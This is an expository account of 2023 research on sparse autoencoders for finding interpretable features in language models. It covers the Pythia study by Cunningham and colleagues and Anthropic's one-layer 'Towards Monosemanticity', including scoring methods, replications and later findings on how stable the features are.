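Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, which has no neurons to interpret and where the training method worked better than on MLP layers. They shared one matrix between the encoder and decoder, partly to save memory. They also expected each feature's encoder and decoder directions to be nearly the same, and by sharing the matrix they avoided having to choose which one to call the feature's direction.

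The researchers ran a Pythia model on text from the Pile and saved its activations at one layer. They trained each autoencoder on between 5 million and 50 million activations and went through the data one to three times, with larger dictionaries taking longer to converge. For the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many features as the residual stream had dimensions. For Pythia-70M, this meant 1,024 features and only about half a million weights.

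The trained autoencoders almost always had negative numbers in *c*, the list that shifts each feature's threshold, so a feature was active only when the activation pointed strongly in its direction. This filtered out interference from overlapping features.

The researchers also varied the strength of the L1 penalty and found that accuracy fell smoothly as the penalty rose. Conjecture had hoped to find signs that a dictionary was the right size. Cunningham and colleagues took the smooth curve as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse features, though they said confirming this would take many more experiments.

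### How to read the scores

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had introduced the automated scoring procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* and applied it to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's announcement, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8. The superposition hypothesis would predict low scores for neurons, but GPT-4 was also worse than people at writing descriptions. The score therefore depends on the abilities of the describing and predicting models as well as the clarity of the feature, and it is most useful for comparing sets of features scored by the same procedure.

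Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make its predictions on ten fragments, mixing random ones with ones in which the feature was highly active. Random fragments alone would be the fairest test if there were enough of them, because a good description should also predict when a feature is inactive. But ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and a feature that responds to something rare will probably not be strongly active in any of them. The researchers also skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments they searched, so the scores leave out the rarest features as well as the dead ones.

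Mixing the two kinds of fragment can give a misleadingly high score. Suppose a direction is strongly active throughout any text full of numbers, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to numeric values. The predictions might look like this:

| Fragment | True values | Predicted values | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | 8, 10, 8, 10 | 10, 10, 8, 8 | 0 |
| Ordinary sentence | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0 |
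| Both together | all eight | all eight | 0.94 |

The description doesn't predict which tokens within a fragment make the direction more active. It scores 0.94 only because it separates price lists from ordinary sentences.

Cunningham had described this problem in July 2023 in *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*. On a mix of highly active and random fragments, the learned features in one layer of the residual stream scored no better than the stream's individual coordinates. They scored better when he used only the highly active fragments or only the random ones. The September paper therefore reports scores on random fragments as well as on the mixture.

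The paper also lists the first five features of one dictionary, from layer 1 of Pythia-70M. Their order in the dictionary is arbitrary, so this is a fair sample, though a very small one:

| GPT-4's description, paraphrased | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
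| The number 5 and, less strongly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is about 0.31, and one description predicted its feature's activations worse than chance. The feature with the highest score also seems to respond to several unrelated things. GPT-4 can list two or three triggers in one description, so a high score does not prove that a feature is monosemantic.

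### Comparison with other directions

To find out whether these scores were good, the researchers scored 150 learned features and 150 directions from each of four alternatives:

- **Individual coordinates.** These correspond to neurons in an MLP layer. In the residual stream they are just the separate numbers in the activation.
- **Random directions.** These show what the procedure gives for directions that nobody has chosen for any reason.
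- **Principal component analysis (PCA).** This standard method finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the activations vary most.
- **Independent component analysis (ICA).** This method looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent of one another as possible.

PCA and ICA cannot find more directions than the activations have dimensions. If the model uses superposition to store more features than dimensions, these methods must miss some features or mix them together.

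In the early layers of Pythia-70M's residual stream, the learned features scored far higher than all four alternatives. But by layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in layer 5, the last layer, the learned features were barely better than the alternatives. Individual coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, as the theory predicts.

ICA was the strongest alternative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this is because it looks for directions whose values do not follow a bell curve. Interference from many overlapping features should add up to roughly a bell curve, whereas a real feature is usually zero and occasionally large. However, ICA had less data, only about 4 million activations from the residual stream, because it was slow to converge. Cunningham doubted that more data would help much, because ICA has no room for the rare features that extra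 data would reveal, but he thought ICA might do better than it had in the paper.

The learned features also had an advantage unrelated to their directions. Because of the negative thresholds, each was active only on its clearest examples, while a PCA direction counts as active on about half of all inputs. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers limited PCA and ICA to the few strongest directions on each token, matching the average number of active features in a sparse autoencoder. This explained only a small part of the gap.

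On random fragments alone, all the methods scored much lower, but the learned features still did best, especially in the early layers. This test probably underestimates the learned features, because they are active less often than the alternatives and so the fragments contain fewer examples of any pattern.

Dictionary size made little difference to the scores, even for dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions. These smaller dictionaries did reconstruct the activations less accurately. The scores therefore show that sparse directions are easier to describe, but they are not direct evidence that the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

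It is unclear why the advantage faded in later layers. Sparse autoencoders may work less well there, or the scoring may be the problem. Features in late layers can be more complex, and are often best explained by the token they make the model predict next. GPT-4 was given only the text that activated a feature, not the feature's effect on the output. Bills and colleagues had also found that language models did poorly with patterns involving the previous or next token. When OpenAI applied the method to neurons, it also suspected that later layers were harder to explain.

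Other researchers questioned the descriptions themselves. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. One test checks whether a neuron is active on all the texts that fit its description and no others. The other treats the description as a causal claim and changes the neuron to see whether the model behaves accordingly. Cunningham's team also ran separate experiments to test whether Pythia used the features.

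### Swapping features between two sentences

The main experiment of this kind used a task called indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the correct name, Bob. Researchers had already studied this behaviour closely in GPT-2.

The experiment used pairs of sentences that differed only in the name of the person receiving the object, such as Bob in the base sentence and Vanessa in the target sentence. The question was how many features the researchers had to copy from one sentence to the other before the model answered as if it had read the target sentence. They used layer 11 of Pythia-410M, which is the middle of the model, and a dictionary trained on about 7 million activations. The procedure was:

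1. Run the model on the target sentence, and save its predictions and the activation of every feature at every token.
2. Run the model on the base sentence as far as layer 11, and calculate the feature activations there.
3. For a chosen set of features, replace the base sentence's values with the target sentence's values.
4. Let the model finish, and compare its predictions with those for the target sentence.

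The third step changes the activation *a* at each token to

a′ = a + Σⱼ (tⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ,

where fⱼ is the activation of feature *j* in the base sentence, tⱼ is its activation in the target sentence, and dⱼ is its direction. Suppose one feature stood for Bob and another for Vanessa, each with strength 3 when its name was the answer. The edit would subtract three units of the Bob direction and add three of the Vanessa direction. It leaves everything else as it was, including whatever part of the activation the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

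The researchers measured the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Suppose the model gives Vanessa a probability of 80% after the target sentence. If the edited model gives her 40%, and we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is

0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38.

If further edits raise the probability to 70%, it falls to about 0.03.

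The researchers used an existing algorithm for finding the important parts of a network to order the features, so that each additional one usually brought the predictions closer to the target. The algorithm based this order on the average result over 50 examples. The researchers ran it separately on the PCA directions, so that these had their own order rather than one suited to the sparse features.

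The sparse features needed fewer edits than PCA to produce the same change in the predictions, and the edits were smaller in total. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

PCA did better in one respect. With enough edits, it could match the target predictions exactly, because its directions together describe every activation completely. The sparse dictionaries always left some difference, and sparser dictionaries left more.

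This was stronger evidence than the scores, because it showed that changing a small number of features changes what the model does. But it covered a single, simple task, and PCA was the only established method in the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues expected similar results on other tasks, since they had not trained the dictionary for any particular task, but they said more work was needed to confirm this.

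### Apostrophes and closing parentheses

The researchers also examined a few features in detail. One was active mostly on apostrophes, though its weaker activations were often on other punctuation. When they removed it from the residual stream, the model's prediction of the token "s" fell the most. This is consistent with the feature helping the model complete words such as "let's" and possessives such as "Dave's".

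The researchers removed a feature by reducing the activation along its direction only until the feature was no longer active. This changes the activation less than deleting the whole direction, which would also affect overlapping features.

The dictionary had several apostrophe features, each for a different context. One responded to the apostrophe in "I'll" and "they'll", another to the one in "don't" and "won't", and a third to the one after "O", which predicts endings such as "Brien" and "clock". The best match the researchers displayed from the residual stream's own coordinates was much less specific. Apostrophes were common among its highest values but explained little of the rest.

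The team did not choose these examples at random. They found the apostrophe feature by running the model on a sentence about someone called Dave and checking which features were most active on the apostrophe. The two most active were a feature that mostly reads one unusually large coordinate and the feature for names such as O'Brien. The apostrophe feature shows that the method can find a clear feature, but not how often it does.

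The team also found many features for whole contexts, such as medical text, German and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the team's summary for other researchers, reports these features in answer to a possible objection that the method finds only features for single tokens, which are the easiest kind to recognise.

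The closing-parenthesis feature came from the last layer of Pythia-70M, where the automated scores were least impressive. It activated on tokens inside parentheses. When the researchers passed its direction through the matrix that produces the model's predictions, the top tokens were all versions of a closing parenthesis.

They then traced what caused the feature to activate. They picked 20 texts on which it had at least half its maximum strength and ran the model on them repeatedly, each time removing a different feature from the layer before. The features whose removal weakened the original feature most were its main causes. They repeated the process for those features, which produced a tree of causes going back through the model. The earlier features included ones for dates, acronyms and phrases, all of which often come before a closing parenthesis.

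For a dictionary of about 2,000 features, one step of this search means running 20 texts through the model about 2,000 times. That is practical for a six-layer model but would take much more compute for a large one. The researchers also tried a less compute-intensive method that used only the model's weights. They passed a feature's direction from layer 4 through the next MLP layer and compared the result with the features in layer 5, but found no meaningful connections.

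### What the dictionaries missed

With a complete dictionary, the model would work as well on reconstructed activations as on the originals. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing at random from 25 equally likely tokens. The average loss rose by about 0.47, a large increase for replacing the activations in a single layer.

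The lost information might consist of features that the dictionary had not learned, or of properties that the model does not represent as directions. A larger dictionary or longer training would not recover the second kind. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* states that the team had not found all the features. It also mentions preliminary results from layer 4 of GPT-2 small, where the team had trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. Perplexity rose by only 2.6. The two figures are not directly comparable because the model and the text were different, but the result suggested that a better training objective could recover much of the loss.

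Sparse autoencoders were harder to apply to MLP layers, except the early ones. Many of the learned features were more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as the layer had neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active often enough to score. That left fewer working features than neurons, although a large dictionary is meant to provide more.

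Dead features appeared in MLP layers even without the L1 penalty. The researchers attributed this to the non-linear function, which leaves a large part of the activation space empty. A feature that points into the empty part tends to stay dead. Using separate matrices for encoding and decoding kept more features alive. In the residual stream, dictionaries could have at least four times as many features as there were dimensions before some features began to die. The team did not reinitialize dead features for this paper but planned to in future work.

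### What the work required

The project needed access to a language model's parameters, but the model did not have to be one used in production. All the text came from public collections, and the team published its code. One training run took less than an hour on a single A40, a data-centre graphics card. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, provided the computing resources through EleutherAI.

Cunningham and colleagues say their method used orders of magnitude less compute than training the original models. This looks like an answer to Conjecture's warning that extracting a large model's features might take more compute than training it. However, their dictionaries were small and left out much of what the model represents, so the compute needed for a complete dictionary remained unknown.

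The scoring was expensive for a supporting part of the study. With 150 features for each of the five methods, a single layer required 750 descriptions from GPT-4 and predictions from GPT-3.5 for 7,500 fragments. Cunningham had called the process rather expensive in *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*. OpenAI covered the expense with a grant of credits from its programme for outside researchers, and it had already published the scoring code. The team didn't need access to the internal activity of OpenAI's models. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic commented on the work.

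Small grants paid for much of the researchers' time. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported Riggs Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months, according to its report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). It also supported Cunningham, who had taken part in the MATS programme. Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. At Riggs Smith's rate, four months of work by three people would cost about $80,000. This estimate is rough, because the others may have had different rates and it leaves out the donated computing and credits.

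Cunningham later moved to Anthropic, and by January 2025 he had co-authored a note from its interpretability team on better ways to train sparse autoencoders.

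## October 2023: Anthropic's features in a one-layer model

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, 19 days after the Pythia paper. The method was almost the same, but the 24 authors studied the features of a single small layer in much more detail. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-block transformer for the study, with 512 neurons in its MLP layer. They used Claude only to describe features and test the descriptions.

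### A deliberately simple model

In 2021, Anthropic researchers had managed to analyse a one-layer transformer without an MLP layer. They considered a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer to be the simplest language model that they still profoundly did not understand.

The model's simplicity also had practical advantages. A small model probably has fewer features, so a dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover most of them. The team could also train the model on 100 billion tokens, far more than its size would normally justify, hoping to get cleaner features. Because the MLP layer is the last before the output, a feature's effect on the predictions is almost proportional to its activation. In a deeper model, later layers can change that effect in complicated ways.

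This last advantage made it less certain that the results would carry over to deeper models. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged the problem and pointed to work on multilayer models, including the Pythia results, as reassurance.

Anthropic's researchers trained two copies of the transformer, A and B, on the same data with the same settings but different random starting weights. Most of the paper is about A. They used B to test whether a second model would have the same features.

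### Why the team gave up on preventing superposition

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped that a model without superposition might be possible, though perhaps it would perform less well. The Anthropic team tried to build one by forcing neurons to activate sparsely, in the extreme case only one at a time. A layer with only one active neuron cannot represent features as overlapping combinations of neurons, so it has no superposition. But Brian Chen examined models whose neurons usually activated alone and found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

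Chen also devised the example of one on-off neuron and four equally common features, in which the model's loss is lower when the neuron responds to two features than when it responds to one. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a guess among *k* equally likely tokens has a loss of ln *k*.

The result depends on how the loss treats uncertainty. If the loss were instead the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, a guess among *k* tokens would cost 1 − 1/*k*:

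| Features that turn the neuron on | Language-model loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| One | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Two | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under squared error, a monosemantic neuron can do as well as a polysemantic one, so sparse autoencoders, which train on squared error, get less benefit from merging features. Language models train on a different loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make them fully monosemantic.

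The example also depends on features outnumbering neurons. With three neurons, each could represent one feature, and all three being off could represent the fourth. But a language model has to handle far more properties of text than any practical layer has neurons, so there is still pressure for features to share neurons.

### Why a simpler method seemed safer

The remaining option was dictionary learning on an ordinary model, and a few months earlier the team had been unsure it would work. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), sparse decompositions sometimes suggested simple hypotheses about what a model was doing. The researchers were not yet convinced that the resulting features were fundamental parts of the model and not just a convenient way of looking at it. They were drawn to the kind of autoencoder Conjecture had used, but found it fragile and sensitive to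 its settings.

Anthropic's researchers worried that more powerful methods might find features the model cannot use, because finding the sparsest explanation of an activation exactly is NP-hard. No known algorithm can solve such problems efficiently in every case, and a language model certainly doesn't solve them between one layer and the next. The standard methods had also overfitted. The paper credits Conjecture's researchers with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one approach among several.

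The team never found a satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working. In May it had proposed measuring the total information needed to write down the dictionary and all the feature activations. A larger dictionary takes more information, but sparser activations take less, and on artificial data the total was lowest at the true number of features. On the real model, the measure did not generally match the researchers' impressions of which features were interpretable. They relied instead on inspecting features, checking how often each was active, measuring the reconstruction error and testing ideas on toy models.

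### Training and resampling

Bricken and colleagues ran the transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile and recorded the MLP activations at 250 tokens in each, for a total of 10 billion. They trained each autoencoder for a million steps on 8,192 activations at a time, or just over 8 billion in total, without repeating any. Cunningham's team had used at most 50 million. The Anthropic researchers thought more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret.

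Their dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one for each neuron, to 131,072. They did most of the detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

To deal with dead features, they used this resampling procedure:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, find every feature that has not been active in the previous 12,500 steps, which cover about 100 million activations.
2. Measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activations.
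3. For each dead feature, draw one of these activations at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale the chosen activation to length one and use it as the feature's new direction. Point the feature's encoder row the same way, but make it only a fifth as long as the average row of a live feature.
5. Set the feature's threshold term to zero and clear what the training algorithm has stored about the old weights.

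Because of the squaring, an activation with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be chosen, so new features tend to start where the loss is highest. The short encoder row keeps a new feature weakly active at first to limit how much it disturbs the others. Even so, the loss jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training fail.

At the end, 168 of the 4,096 features were dead and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million. That left 3,636 working features, about seven for every neuron. In the Pythia experiments, dictionaries for MLP layers had sometimes ended up with fewer working features than neurons.

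### Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew

The researchers closely examined four features, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data with 64 ordinary characters). They admitted that they had cherry-picked these features because a simple program can recognise all four kinds of text, which provides an objective check. No such program could identify text about fantasy games, for example.

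For each kind of text, the program calculates

score = ln [P(text | kind) / P(text)],

which is positive if the text is more probable as an example of that kind than as ordinary text. For DNA, the numerator treats the text as a random string of the letters A, C, G and T. The denominator multiplies the general frequencies of the tokens. Suppose that the tokens AGT and GCC each make up one in a million tokens. As DNA, the six letters have a probability of (¼)⁶, or about 0.00024. As ordinary text, the two tokens have a probability of 10⁻¹². The ratio is about 240 million, and the score is about 19.

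| Feature in model A | Correlation with the program's result | Correlation with the closest feature in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The figure for base64 seems to be low mainly because the program also gives positive scores to hexadecimal numbers, for which the dictionary has a separate feature. For DNA, most of the disagreements the team inspected were real sequences that the program had missed, for example because they contained a space.

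Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. The share rises to 98% where the activation is above 5, and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active. Weak activations have little effect on the output, but the researchers conceded that the feature might be somewhat polysemantic there. The feature also misses some Arabic, including several occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the"). A different Arabic feature is active in exactly those places.

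It would be hard to tell from the neurons alone that the model represents Arabic. When the team looked at the 20 texts that most strongly activated each neuron, they found Arabic in only one text, for one neuron. The Arabic feature's direction gives substantial weight to 27 neurons. The neuron whose activations best matched the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which is a sensible use of superposition because a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

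### Effects on the model's output

An autoencoder is trained only on a language model's activations, so its features could reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. Measuring a feature's effect on the model's output is a separate test, because the autoencoder's training doesn't use that effect.

In a one-layer model, the weights after the MLP layer show roughly how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of each possible next token. The Arabic feature most raises the chance of Arabic characters and fragments of them. Bricken and colleagues also removed the feature while the model was processing Arabic text. The model then predicted the Arabic tokens less accurately, but it better predicted a full stop, which other scripts also use.

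Bricken and colleagues then steered the model by holding a feature at the highest value they had observed. They prompted it with the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, which would normally lead to more numbers. They report that the model produced Arabic text when they activated the Arabic feature and base64 when they activated the base64 feature. Together with the removal test, this is good evidence that the model uses these features, although it is weak evidence about the thousands that the team did not choose by hand.

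### How interpretable is a typical feature?

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored a random set of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He wrote down an interpretation of each and scored it out of 14, with up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the effects on the next token fitted it and 3 for how specific it was. He scored examples from different parts of the activation range separately to avoid relying on the strongest activations alone.

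The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the author doing the scoring could not even form a hypothesis. The gap is too large to be chance, but one author's judgement is limited evidence of how interpretable the features are in absolute terms.

The team used Claude to test many more features. Claude saw up to 49 examples of text with a feature's activations and wrote a description of the feature. In a new conversation, it used that description to predict the activations in 60 other examples of nine tokens each. About half of these came from across the feature's activation range, which is a harder test than telling the feature's strongest activations from random text. Claude's predictions were again much better for features than for neurons.

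Claude also used each description to predict the feature's effect on the output. It judged whether each of 100 tokens could plausibly come next, where 50 were among those the feature favoured most and 50 were random. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test partly addresses a gap in the Pythia study, where the descriptions did not account for what a feature made the model predict.

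The scores for activations depend heavily on the choice of examples. A typical feature is active on one token in a thousand to one in a million. When the researchers reweighted the examples to match these real frequencies, many features scored close to zero. Almost all the weight then fell on text where the feature was inactive, so a description scored very badly if it even occasionally predicted activity there.

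A control experiment also showed that a high automated score is weak evidence that a feature matters to the model. The team shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on its activations. The resulting features had a higher median automated score for activations than the real model's features. Many of them responded to only one token, which made them trivial to describe, and they reflected the text more than the model. Jermyn's ratings and the test on next tokens both favoured the real model, so the control does not undermine the main result.

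### How much of the layer the features recover

The researchers also replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They expressed the result as a share of what the layer contributes:

share recovered = (L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L′ is its loss with the reconstructions, and L₀ is its loss when every MLP activation is zero. If these were 3.00, 3.21 and 4.00, for example, the share would be 0.79/1.00, or 79%. The dictionary with 4,096 features did recover 79%, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

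These percentages make the results look better than they are, because the baseline is a model whose MLP activations are all zero, which performs very badly. Bricken and colleagues called the figures an overestimate and mentioned unpublished experiments in which a transformer with a much smaller MLP layer did about as well. In the one-layer model that Neel Nanda used for his replication, replacing every activation with the average one recovered 25%, although the average contains no information about the text. If the same were true of Anthropic's model, 79% would be 72% of the way from that higher baseline to the original model's performance.

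The unexplained remainder may also contain most of the features. The researchers expected a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would require more features than the last. They kept finding new and rarer features as they used larger dictionaries, even though the layer had only 512 neurons.

### Do two models learn the same features?

For each feature in model A's dictionary, the team found the feature in model B's dictionary whose activations correlated best with its own over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons the same way. Each feature had eight times as many candidate matches as each neuron, but rarely active features seldom correlate by chance, so the larger pool is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

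Two features with similar activations can have different output weights. One pair responds to the abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citation codes. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights are negatively correlated. Both predict the full stop that comes next, and their effects differ only on tokens that other parts of the model have probably already ruled out. When Bricken and colleagues counted only effects on tokens that actually followed, pairs with similar activations usually had similar effects.

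The researchers called this evidence that features have some existence beyond individual models, but did not claim that models are fundamentally made of features. Models A and B had the same architecture and training data, which made agreement between them more likely. However, earlier Anthropic models with a different design had also contained neurons that responded to base64, hexadecimal numbers and words in capitals.

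Later studies found less agreement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting weights. For an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, like Anthropic's, were more consistent than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activation space, but not a complete and universal list of what the model uses.

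Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across autoencoders account for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions. The others mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text and have little effect individually. Different autoencoders can still find the same small region of activation space and divide it into different features, so the features that do not recur are not simply noise. Anthropic's median of 0.72 is therefore compatible with many features not recurring, especially in bigger dictionaries.

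### Feature splitting

Dictionaries of different sizes show the same model at different levels of detail. The dictionary with 512 features has one base64 feature, which is active on every token of a base64 string. The one with 4,096 has three, and together they cover about the same tokens:

- one responds mainly to letters
- one responds mainly to digits
- one responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text

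Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. At first they could not see why the model would need more than one base64 feature.

The separate digit feature is useful because two digits in a row normally form a single token. The token after a single digit therefore probably doesn't begin with a digit, even in a random base64 string. The digit feature predicts nearly the same tokens as the letter feature, but gives much less weight to digits.

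The feature for encoded text took longer to identify. The main clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Computers store a space as the number 32, or 00100000 in binary. Base64 regroups the 24 bits of three spaces as 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, or 8, 2, 0 and 32, which it writes as I, C, A and g. When the researchers decoded the strings that most strongly activated this feature, they found readable text. The strings for the other two features did not decode to readable text. Nobody on the team had expected such a small model to make this distinction.

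Features for common words split as well. In one large dictionary, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. A small dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which predicts words such as "denominator" and "remainder". In a larger one, a feature for "the" in texts about machine learning predicts "dataset" and "classifier". Features can also merge as the dictionary grows, so the pattern is not a simple tree.

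It is unclear how much of this splitting reflects the model itself, because the L1 penalty encourages it. Suppose a model represents the token "the" and the topic of physics as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. With a single feature for "the in physics", it can reconstruct the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Given enough spare features, training will favour the combined feature even if the model represents the two properties separately.

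Bricken and colleagues recognised that the penalty might push too far towards sparsity, but they thought the model itself also used such combinations to some extent. Two separate features can only add their effects, raising the probability of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics, while a combined feature can more sharply predict nouns that follow "the" in physics.

They suggested that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of very specific features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise groups of them. If this is right, choosing the correct dictionary size matters less than Conjecture had feared, because a dictionary that is too small still gives a usable, coarser picture. They also considered that some features might be continuous ranges of directions, in which case splitting might never end and there would be no correct number of features to find.

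Splitting also changed the team's view of superposition. In the toy models of 2022, features were spread out fairly evenly, but here related features clustered in similar directions. The team thought this was mainly because related features have similar effects on the output.

Features can also activate one another through the text the model writes. The base64 feature makes base64 tokens more likely, which keep the feature active. Names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE involve two features, one that responds to capitals and predicts an underscore, and another that responds to an underscore and predicts capitals. In a larger dictionary, a chain of features reproduces part of a standard phrase from software licences, which the model appears to have memorised.

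### Neel Nanda's replication

Anthropic published comments from outside researchers with the paper. One of these researchers, Neel Nanda, reported in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) that the core results seemed to replicate. He used an openly available one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, trained on web text and Python code. His autoencoder had 16,384 features and took about 12 hours to train on a single workstation graphics card. Outsiders could do the work at this scale without a company's resources, but Bricken and colleagues expected the leading AI companies to be well suited to the engineering that larger models would need.

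The autoencoder recovered 92% of the MLP layer's contribution. Excluding very rare features, six of the first eight that Nanda looked at seemed interpretable. One responded to titles and headlines, and another responded to phrases such as "and I" and predicted "'ll" next. To Nanda's surprise, about 92% of the features were spread over many neurons. The median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, which supports Anthropic's decision to use separate matrices for the two.

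About 60% of Nanda's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rare features had almost identical encoder directions, though their decoder directions had little in common. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. A second autoencoder, trained from different starting weights, had a similar cluster with nearly the same encoder direction (cosine similarity 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real about the language model, but he could not work out what. When he trained another autoencoder that could not use the direction, it formed a new cluster around a different one.

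One reader suggested that these were useless features on their way to becoming dead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave a similar explanation the following February. Some of a transformer's neurons are weakly active on almost all text. After the autoencoder subtracts its vector *b*, their values are roughly constant, so putting weight on them can raise a feature's threshold. Training keeps pushing features that never learn a useful direction to be less active, and they all end up with their weight on these same neurons. If this is right, the shared direction depends on the language model but doesn't represent anything in the text, so agreement between training runs isn't enough to show that a direction is meaningful.

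Anthropic's dictionary of 4,096 features had far fewer rare features than Nanda's, and he suspected his simpler resampling was the cause. He had given rare features new random weights instead of aiming them, as Anthropic did, at poorly reconstructed activations. Arthur Conmy's *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023) compared the two approaches on the same open model, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features. Resampling with random weights recovered much less of the layer's contribution than a version of Anthropic's procedure did. Conmy's runs were short, and he did not test whether the features were interpretable. By April 2024, Anthropic had stopped resampling because less than 1% of features were dead at the end of training under its newer settings.

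## How alike and how independent the two 2023 results were

Three days after Anthropic's paper appeared, Robert Huben, a co-author of the Pythia paper, published a comparison of the two. Both teams had used nearly the same kind of autoencoder, but most of their other choices differed:

| | Pythia study | Anthropic study |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers), both downloaded | One-layer transformer, custom-made |
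| Parameters, not counting the token matrices | 19 million and 302 million | About 200,000 |
| Language model's training text | 300 billion tokens from the Pile | 100 billion tokens from the Pile |
| Layer studied | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 dimensions) | MLP layer (512 neurons) |
| Activations for training each autoencoder | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Expansion factor | 0.5 to 8, mainly 2 | 1 to 256, mainly 8 |
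| Encoder and decoder | One shared matrix | Separate matrices |
| Dead features | No countermeasures | Resampling at four points |
| Automated scoring | Descriptions by GPT-4, predictions by GPT-3.5 | Claude for both |
| Tests of interpretability | Automated scores, compared with four other sets of directions | Blind ratings by one author and automated scores, compared with neurons |
| Tests of effects on the output | Removing features, swapping them between sentences | Removing features, steering |
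| Other analyses | Causes of a feature in earlier layers | Features shared by two models, feature splitting |

### Larger models, fewer activations

The independent researchers studied the larger models. Anthropic did not publish the size of its own, but Huben's estimate is easy to reproduce. With a residual stream of 128 dimensions, a standard attention layer has four matrices of 128 × 128 numbers, and the MLP layer has two of 128 × 512:

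4 × 128² + 2 × 128 × 512 = 196,608

The matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions probably add about 13 million parameters to Anthropic's model, but most of the processing happens elsewhere. If those matrices are excluded from every model, Pythia-70M is almost 100 times as large as Anthropic's model, and Pythia-410M about 1,500 times. The Pythia paper therefore gave better evidence that the method works on ordinary models with many layers.

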